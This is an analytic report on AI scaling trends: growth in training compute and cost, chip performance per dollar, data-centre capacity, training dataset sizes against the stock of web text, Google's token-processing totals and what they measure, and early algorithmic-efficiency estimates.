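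The close match is partly luck, because the two rates don't cover the same years. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) added up the costs of hardware, energy and staff for the most compute-intensive models, spreading the price of the chips over their working life. They found that the cost per model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling every nine and a half months. Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5-fold a year is above that interval. Spending growth may have sped up, or the methods may differ, but in both estimates spending grows much faster than chips improve.

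Chip performance per dollar is the slower factor, and it rises unevenly. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined top speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. By this measure, it has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Nvidia's Blackwell generation raised the yearly gain from 6% before mid-2024 to roughly 100%.

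The pace looks similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in roughly nine years, again doubling every 1.7 years. These speeds come from specification sheets, and a real training run reaches only part of them.

The average also depends on whose chips companies buy. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If Google and Amazon shift more of their spending to their own chips, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip gets faster.

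### Longer training runs

Training compute also equals the number of chips, times their speed, times how long they run. For the five largest models of their day, Epoch AI attributes about 48% of the growth to using more chips. Longer runs contributed about a third since 2018, Epoch AI estimates, which leaves roughly a fifth for faster chips. (These shares are another way of dividing the same growth. A longer run occupies the chips for longer, so the 3.5-fold rise in cost already includes it.)

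The time that leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It cannot grow like this for long, because waiting has a value. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A longer run does more work, but the developer must start it earlier, with older chips and less efficient methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on that date achieves

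E(L) = k · L · e^(−gL)

where k is a constant that depends on the budget. The first L is the gain from training for longer, and the exponential is the penalty for starting earlier. E is largest when L = 1/g, and any longer run produces a worse model than a later start would have.

Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year. The combined growth rate is then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year, which makes the longest worthwhile training run L = 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the two rates, the estimate ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If methods improved faster, at sixfold a year, the limit would fall to less than six months.

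At the current pace, training times will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the factor of 1.4 that longer training times had added each year, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by spending more money to build large clusters of chips faster or to spread one run over several sites.

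### Computing capacity worldwide

The world's supply of AI chips is used both to train AI and to run it for users. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every seven months according to the January 2026 estimate, and every nine months according to the October estimate.

Only the January trend covers the boom of 2023. The Epoch AI estimates behind it add up to the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s in Nvidia and Google chips that came onto the market in the last quarter of 2022, and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. That 5.9-fold rise is slightly exaggerated because the 2022 figures for Google are incomplete. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, the rise was 2.6-fold, from 394,000 to just over a million.

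Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may have occurred because buyers were between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next model, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

The total computing power of all AI chips ever sold tripled in 2025, while the computing power sold that year was 2.7 times the amount sold in 2024, according to the May newsletter. Not all of these chips were in use by the end of 2025, because they take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

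Other measures of computing capacity have grown at different rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months since 2019. The number of chips in these machines grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, as did the speed of each chip. The table compares this result with five estimates from other Epoch AI pages, including one for Nvidia chips and one for the largest data centres.

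| Computing power of | Trend window | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| All Nvidia AI chips | since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
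| OpenAI's total capacity | 2023–2025 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |

Every rate in the table is slower than the fivefold growth in training compute. The largest runs have therefore taken a rising share of the world's capacity, by running longer and using more of the available chips. They can grow faster than total capacity only until their share becomes too large.

### Limits of power, chips and money

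Electrical power is the most visible constraint. The leading supercomputers' power needs doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this continues, the largest supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, enough for about seven million American homes, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest data centres of 2026 are only approaching one gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has more recently doubled every ten months, so power has not yet slowed the growth.

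Construction plans suggest that the computing power of the largest AI data centre will grow more slowly after 2026. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling every 11 months, compared with every seven months since August 2024. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that could match Hyperion by then should already be under construction. However, Epoch AI's survey covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute and may have missed some of these sites.

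In 2025, chip supply was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and of capacity for the packaging step that joins the two, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But supply can also rise abruptly. Broadcom, which works with Google to make Google's chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI reports. Even so, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, a sign that demand still exceeded supply.

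Money is probably the tighter limit over the next few years. In 2018 OpenAI took the world's $1 trillion hardware budget as a sign that absolute limits were far away. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres alone will approach that amount in 2026, according to Epoch AI's May newsletter. This is almost 1% of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies paying for it. Their investment has grown by about 70% a year and performance per dollar by 49%, so capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures.

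The leading AI companies have been able to increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The newsletter gives an example in which two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's.

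Even with chips improving by 49% a year, the whole industry would have to raise spending about 2.7-fold a year to keep its computing power growing fourfold annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. The newsletter concludes that this could happen only if AI itself greatly sped up economic growth.

There are also reasons to expect the trend to last for some years. According to Epoch AI's trends dashboard, growth in training compute and cost appears set to continue through 2030. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. A single training run still uses a small share of the world's computing capacity. Training Grok 4 took about 0.15% of the computation that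 the chips operating at the end of 2025 could do in a year at a third of their top speed. If training runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share would double every year and take more than nine years to reach 100%. Companies would run short well before then, since they also need chips for experiments and for their customers.

The two Epoch AI pages differ less about engineering than about whether revenue can keep pace with spending. If it can't and investment stays flat, computing power would still grow because companies would keep adding chips every year. At recent rates of improvement, the computing power they buy each year would double about every 1.7 years.

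## The amount of text used in training

More compute lets a developer train on more text, and the two have grown together. The amount of text is harder to track because published token counts measure different things.

The strictest measure counts only distinct tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's database, counts each example once, so someone who studies 100 photographs of birds ten times has still learned from a dataset of 100. Other sources count the tokens processed in training, which includes every repeat but leaves out text that the developer collected and never used. The two counts can differ widely. For LaMDA, a Google chatbot model from 2022, Epoch AI lists a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports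 that the model was trained on 168 billion.

Developers usually give a count only for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later stages use other material, such as text the model generates itself. Much of the text used in reinforcement learning is of this kind, because the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then teaching a single model to imitate them all. The report's count of 33 trillion tokens excludes all of this later training. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, likewise gives a count of 15.5 trillion tokens for pre-training, which excludes the synthetic (machine-generated) examples of agents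 at work used in a later stage.

The pre-training count can also include synthetic text, and outsiders can rarely tell how much. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases of models that anyone can download. Developers adequately disclosed the size of the training data for 37 releases, but its breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two. DeepSeek's disclosure score fell from 6 to 3 points out of 24 over six releases.

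### Token counts since GPT-2

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for well-known models up to 2025, with the two companies' own counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

| Model | Developer | Released | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
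| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The amount of training text rose about 3,300-fold in just over six years from GPT-2 to Qwen3, doubling every 6.4 months on average. Much of that growth came between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Measured from GPT-3 instead, the doubling time is nine months.

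Sources disagree even about the early counts. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives 4 billion tokens for GPT-2 and almost 13 trillion for GPT-4, while Epoch AI gives 11 billion and 4.9 trillion. Between the two models, the amount of training text doubled every 4.2 months by the first set of counts and every 5.6 months by the second.

The table leaves out OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, which Epoch AI lists at 150 trillion tokens, four times as many as Qwen3. Epoch AI gives no basis for the figure, and it lists a smaller gpt-oss model released the same day at 23 trillion.

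Researchers have also fitted trends to many models at once, and the published rate has risen with nearly every new version.

| Source | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in training dataset sizes* | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| *Will we run out of data?* (2022) | more than 1.5-fold | under 21 months |
| Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months |
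| Our World in Data | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months |

The 2024 estimate used about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, and its 95% interval for the doubling time is 7.5 to 13.4 months. Epoch AI published its latest rate with a list of models from September 2010 to August 2025.

The rates probably rose partly because small datasets fell out of use. Until 2022, many academic models in Epoch AI's list trained on standard collections of between one million and 100 million tokens, and after that almost none did. A line fitted to all the models gets steeper as those with small datasets drop out, even if the largest datasets grow no faster. Excluding gpt-oss, the largest dataset in the list grew from 33 billion tokens in October 2013 to 36 trillion in April 2025. It doubled every 14 months on average, less than half as fast as the fitted trend.

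Growth in the largest training datasets seems to have slowed. Between September 2022 and September 2024, the largest dataset grew from 1.9 trillion tokens to 18 trillion, doubling every 7.4 months. Qwen3 doubled the record seven months later, but DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, was trained on slightly less text than Qwen3. Unless another developer's 2026 model used more, the record has doubled only once in the past two years. The amount of text DeepSeek used doubled about every 15 months between V3 and V4.

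This evidence comes mostly from models that developers release for download. The companies with the most compute don't disclose how much text they use in training, so the amount may still be growing quickly at closed laboratories. Epoch AI included language dataset size on its *Machine Learning Trends* page in 2024, but its trends dashboard no longer gives a growth rate for training data.

### Why text grew with compute

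Training compute C is about 6ND, the rule already used for GPT-3, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, released between May 2020 and December 2021, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, although Gopher had 280 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

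Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best model size for each amount of compute. In the first two, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute. In the third, the best number of tokens grew slightly faster, with an exponent of 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues had kept the number of training tokens fixed across their models, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

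Chinchilla was built to test this result. It used as much compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

The rule of thumb that came out of this work is 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's own ratio. Substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives

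C = 6D²/20, so D = √(20C/6)

Training Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With five times that compute, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the optimal model has 157 billion parameters and is trained on about 3.1 trillion tokens, or √(9.8 × 10²⁴). Both numbers are larger than Chinchilla's by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the optimal amount of text should therefore grow by the same factor each year, doubling about every ten months. Under the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, it would grow only 1.5-fold a year.

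Other researchers have confirmed that text and parameters should grow together. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reviews a finding that the best ratio is lower when the text is better.

Developers soon began training models on far more text than the rule recommends. A smaller model costs less to run for every user, so "overtraining" one in this way can save money. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version had more than 200. Under the rule, the best use of the same compute would have been to train a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. The Llama model was trained on more than three times that much text.

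Training text grew from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 partly because Meta chose to use more tokens per parameter. A developer can raise that ratio again, but each increase lowers the performance it gets from the same compute. The amount of text is now only loosely tied to compute. The two versions of DeepSeek-V4 were trained on almost the same amount of text, although the larger one activates nearly four times as many parameters for each token and so needed about four times the compute.

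### The stock of human text

If datasets keep growing, they will eventually contain all the text people have published. To estimate when, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

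Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted their estimate for quality and repetition. Only 10 to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on, but a model can learn from the same text several times, which they judged to be worth three to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that a single model would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Overtraining would bring the date forward, to 2027 at five times the optimal ratio and to 2025 at 100 times.

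In 2022 the same group wrongly forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It had estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, half of it from books, papers and other curated sources, but Llama 3 alone used 15 trillion in 2024. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

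Disclosed token counts have so far been lower than the 2024 forecast. The largest datasets typically had 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring that to 58 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion, a little over half of that. If datasets grew from there at the same rate, they would reach the size of the stock of text, 300 trillion tokens, around the end of 2028. The stock grows by at most 10% a year, which makes little difference to the date.

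The 300 trillion figure already includes repetition, but several other things could postpone the limit. Synthetic text is the largest potential source of additional text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's whole dataset. Training on such text works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less accurate.

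Images and video would help for a while. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds the equivalent of 1,650 trillion tokens of them. Adding all of them to the text in Google's index would multiply the raw stock by about four, and training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the addition in 20 months. This estimate doesn't show whether images can replace text, but *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that training on both together from an early stage improved the model's handling of both, which suggests that learning from one at least doesn't interfere with learning from the other. Using private messages and closed social media platforms would delay the limit by about a year and a half, but it would violate people's privacy and probably bring lawsuits.

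The remaining option is to need less text. Moonshot chose Kimi K2's training algorithm because it learns more from each token. Developers can also keep enlarging their models while the text stays fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could match the benefit of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. They expect some combination of these methods to succeed, because companies will spend more on data once it becomes scarcer than chips. That seems likely, but it means the number of human-written tokens will become a poorer guide to what models learn from.

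### Twice as much each year

The claim that the amount of text used to train AI doubles each year is roughly right as an average since 2020, but not for every year. In Epoch AI's list, where some of the figures are estimates, a 2016 Google translation system trained on 390 billion tokens still held the record at the end of 2019. The record rose to 1 trillion tokens in 2020 and 1.9 trillion in 2021, did not change in 2022, then rose to 6.2 trillion in 2023, 18 trillion in 2024 and 36 trillion in 2025. The disclosed counts show no sign of another doubling in 2026.

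Reading twice as much does not make a model twice as knowledgeable. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part that no model can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. If β were 0.3, for example, doubling the text would cut the third term by 19% and leave the other two unchanged. Halving the third term would take ten times as much text.

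New text also repeats much of what the model has already been trained on, and a small model can retain less of the text than a large one. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, but the smaller model did worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size.

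## The number of tokens AI systems process in use

DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. In May 2026, Google's models processed that many for people and programs in less than eight hours. The number of tokens processed in use is the most literal meaning of "information processed by AI", and it has grown faster than either computing power or training text.

Google has announced monthly token totals since 2025. *Google I/O 2025* (Pichai, 2025), a speech by the company's chief executive, reported that Google's models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024 and over 480 trillion a year later. Google's *Q2 earnings call* in July 2025 gave a total of over 980 trillion, which The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* dates to June. The next two totals, in quadrillions (thousands of trillions), come from *Q3 earnings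 call* (Pichai, 2025) and *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026).

| Date | Tokens a month | Growth since the previous figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49-fold | 2.1 months |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.0-fold | 1 month |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 1.3-fold | 9.8 months |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 2.5-fold | 5.4 months |

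From May 2025 to May 2026, the total grew 6.7-fold, doubling every 4.4 months on average. Growth was far faster than yearly doubling in both years, but the doubling time was twice as long in the second year as in the first. Within the second year, it ranged from one month to almost ten.

Some of that range comes from uncertain dates. Pichai announced the 480 trillion figure on 20 May 2025, so it may describe April. If it does, the doubling by June took two months. If the October figure describes September, the slowest doubling time falls from 9.8 months to 7.4. Growth in the first year looks steadier. Pichai said in October 2025 that the total had grown more than 20-fold in a year, so it was below 65 trillion in October 2024. The doubling time in the first year was therefore at least 1.8 months up to October 2024 and at most 2.4 months afterwards.

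At the first year's growth rate, the total would have reached about 24 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, more than seven times the actual figure. The slowdown was already visible by October 2025, when the investor Tomasz Tunguz charted the three most recent totals in *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* Growth had slowed compared with the year before, but that summer was also unusually slow, and growth picked up again afterwards.

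Hardware explains part of the slowdown. The computing power of all AI chips sold to date tripled in 2025. If Google's capacity grew at that rate, each unit of capacity had to process 2.2 times as many tokens to produce the 6.7-fold rise. A 49-fold rise would have required 16 times as many. A company can manage a 16-fold increase when it first puts language models into products with billions of users, because it can move chips from other work and start with small models, but it can't do so every year. Google described itself as "supply constrained" in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). When customers want more tokens than a company can serve, the token total reflects how fast the company is adding capacity and making its models more efficient, and demand could be growing faster.

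### Traffic from outside developers

Google publishes a second, narrower and much more regular series for traffic through its application programming interface (API). Outside developers use the API to connect their software to Google's models, and they generally pay by the token. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the API traffic that Google reported for five consecutive quarters: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion.

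A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these five values gives a doubling time of 5.4 months, and every value lies within about 6% of the line. The 19 billion tokens a minute that Pichai reported in mid-May 2026 also fits if the quarterly figures describe the end of each quarter. Few measures of AI have kept so close to a schedule, but these values cover only one year. Growth was faster the year before. Tunguz puts API traffic at about 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024 and over 430 trillion a year later, a 52-fold increase, or a doubling every 2.1 months.

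The API's 19 billion tokens a minute come to about 830 trillion a month, roughly a quarter of the 3.2 quadrillion that Google processed in May 2026. The share had been almost the same in October 2025. The rest must come mainly from Google's own products. By October 2026 the API alone carried about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, more than Google's total a year earlier. If the API still accounted for a quarter, the total had reached about 5.5 quadrillion. This is a guess that assumes the share stayed near its level on the two earlier dates, since Pichai's July remarks updated the API figure but gave no new monthly total.

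More recent announcements concern single models. Pichai told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that Gemini 4 Argon processed almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as Gemini 3 had. Gemini 4 Neon, launched in November 2026, passed 100 trillion on the API within two weeks, according to Kapila in *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon*. That averages 5 billion tokens a minute, about a sixth of the October API traffic. Cumulative totals like these can only rise, and developers probably moved much of the work from older models, so not all of the tokens are additional.

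### What counts as a processed token

Processed tokens include both those a model reads and those it writes, and the same text can count many times. A chat model has no memory between messages, so the software sends it the whole conversation again each time the user writes something. Suppose someone asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets ten answers of 400 tokens each. The conversation contains 5,000 tokens, but the model reads 100 tokens before the first answer, 600 before the second and 4,600 before the tenth, for a total of 23,500. It also writes 4,000, so it processes 27,500 tokens, 5.5 times the length of the conversation.

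With twenty questions, the number is 105,000 tokens, almost four times as many for a conversation twice as long. Agents also add the result of each step to a record and reread it before the next step, so as tasks get longer, the number of tokens processed grows faster than the amount of new text. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading, but Pichai did not specify in any of his statements whether Google's total includes cached tokens.

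Reasoning tokens also make up a large part of the total. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users usually see only a summary of these steps or nothing. A 50-token question with a 200-token answer comes to 250 tokens. If the model first writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 4,250, or 17 times as many.

That ratio is realistic. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version, as The Decoder reported in July 2025. Now suppose that the number of requests stays constant and that a fraction f of them moves from the old version to the new one. The total number of tokens is then multiplied by

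1 + 16f

which equals 2 when f is one sixteenth. If only 6% of requests had moved to the reasoning model, Google's total would have doubled without anyone asking a single extra question. Nobody outside Google knows how many requests moved, but this is enough to make the doubling of early summer 2025 weak evidence of a sudden rise in use.

Some tokens come from text that no user requested. Google Search puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results, and more than 2.5 billion people a month see one. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google offers no official way to turn them off. These summaries could make up a small or large share of the total. If each of those people triggered one summary a day and each summary took 1,000 tokens, the summaries would use 75 trillion tokens a month, or 2% of the total. If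 the model also read 9,000 tokens of web pages before writing each one, the share would be 23%.

The total probably includes images, sound and video, though Google doesn't list them separately. Their use is rising. Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* (2026) reports that nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, used voice or images in early 2026. By October it was one in five, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, although that figure also counts documents. The total may also include tokens from the AI tools that Google's own programmers use, which rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. At the May rate, they would make up about 3% of the monthly total.

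### Computing effort or use

Pichai calls tokens a "great proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues instead that Google's token count mainly reflects how much computing the company does, and that it is probably growing mainly because of reasoning models.

Google's figures for its Gemini app, a chatbot, support the view that tokens and use can grow at different rates. In the second quarter of 2025, daily requests in the app rose by just over 50% from the quarter before, while Google's total tokens doubled in a month or two. In the third quarter, queries in the app tripled, but total tokens rose by a third between June and October. The app is one of many Google products, which may explain some of the mismatch, but anyone estimating the growth in requests from the growth in tokens would still have guessed too high in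 the second quarter and too low in the third.

Over a longer period, the growth in requests and the growth in tokens match more closely. In the year to May 2026, daily requests in the app grew more than sevenfold and Google's total tokens grew 6.7-fold. The app's monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million, so each user made about three times as many requests as before, on average. If requests grew at a similar rate in Google's other products, most of that year's token growth came from more requests and little from longer ones.

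Tokens aren't a reliable measure of computing effort either. Running a trained model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model that activates 200 billion parameters per token does 20 times as much arithmetic per token as one that activates 10 billion, but a token from either model counts the same. Google serves models of very different sizes, and its serving cost per unit fell by 78% during 2025, so its computing bill rose more slowly than its token count.

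Payments are better evidence that people value the output. Google reported that revenue from cloud products built on its generative models grew year on year by more than 200% in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 400% in the fourth and nearly 800% in the first quarter of 2026. The last figure is from Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*. Revenue was therefore more than three times, nearly five times and nearly nine times its level a year earlier.

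When The Decoder published its criticism in October 2025, tokens had grown more than 20-fold in a year and this revenue only about threefold. By the following spring, revenue was growing ninefold, faster than the 6.7-fold growth in tokens. The comparison is rough, because the revenue comes only from cloud customers while the tokens include free products, and because Pichai gave percentages without dollar amounts. A ninefold rise from a small base may still be small next to what Google spends on data centres. PC Gamer's complaint that Google measures success in users and tokens instead of profit still applies.

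The number of heavy customers has also grown, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace of API traffic. As of October 2025, nearly 150 cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens over the previous 12 months, and nearly 500 had passed that mark by July 2026. Google Cloud's total revenue, which includes storage and rented chips, slightly more than doubled (up 103%) in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). API tokens more than quadrupled over the same period.

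### Comparing companies

Other companies' token figures are hard to compare with Google's. Nearly 350 Google customers each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December 2025, while Microsoft expected over 250 of its customers to each pass 1 trillion in a year. These thresholds are nearly equal, since 100 billion tokens a month is 1.2 trillion a year, and on these numbers Google had more customers above its threshold. Tunguz overlooked the difference in periods and concluded that Microsoft's threshold was ten times as high.

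The number of tokens processed through the routing service OpenRouter grew 25-fold in a year, almost four times as much as Google's total did in the year to May 2026. A small service can grow this fast by winning customers who were already buying tokens elsewhere, which would raise its own total without raising the world's. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. These differences have little effect on one company's growth rate as long as it keeps its method, but different companies' totals can't be added together without adjustment.

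### Tokens as information

A text token can be converted to bits. It is one item from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and identifying one item in a list of V takes log₂ V bits. A list of 262,144 items, which is large for a current model, needs 18 bits. If all of Google's tokens in May 2026 were text, they came to

3.2 × 10¹⁵ × 18 / 8 = 7.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or about 7 petabytes a month. That would fit on 360 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

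For text, 18 bits per token is an upper limit, because it assumes that every token on the list is equally likely to come next. Real text is far more predictable. If the earlier words narrowed the choice to 16 equally likely tokens, each would carry 4 bits of information in Shannon's sense, and the monthly total would fall to 1.6 petabytes. Rereading the same conversation adds no information in this sense, because the text is already known.

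At this monthly rate, Google's tokens would total at most about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ bytes in a year. By Hilbert and López's count, the world communicated about 2 × 10²¹ bytes in 2007, most of it television. Google's yearly total is about 1/23,000 of that. Even if it kept doubling every 4.4 months, as in the latest year, it would take more than five years to reach the 2007 total.

The comparison covers only Google, and the world communicates far more now than it did in 2007. It also treats images and video as text. A text token carries at most 18 bits, but models usually take in a picture as long lists of numbers, so a picture token can carry much more. Even if Google's tokens carried 100 times as much on average, the yearly total would still be less than half a percent of the 2007 figure.

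Counting bits also leaves out most of the work the models do. A model that activates 20 billion parameters performs about 40 billion operations for each token, or more than two billion per bit at the upper limit of bits per token. People pay for the result of that arithmetic, and a short answer may take more of it than a long one. The answer need not contain any new information in Shannon's sense, because someone who had the model, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose each token could reproduce it exactly.

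Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, more than six times the estimated 510 trillion tokens of text on all the web pages in its index. The monthly total is about 390,000 tokens for every person on Earth, enough to fill three novels. Most of these tokens must be text that the models have processed before or generated themselves.

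## The computing power and money needed for a fixed level of performance

Google's serving cost per unit fell by 78% in 2025, and analysts have tried to measure how fast such savings build up across the industry. They fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and track how much computing power or money it takes to reach it from year to year. When they count training compute, they call the result algorithmic efficiency. If one developer needs F₀ FLOP to reach a score and another later reaches it with F₁ FLOP, efficiency has risen by a factor of F₀/F₁.

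Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ was enough by 2019. With the 2019 methods, the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in five and a half days could have reached the same accuracy in about three hours. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months.

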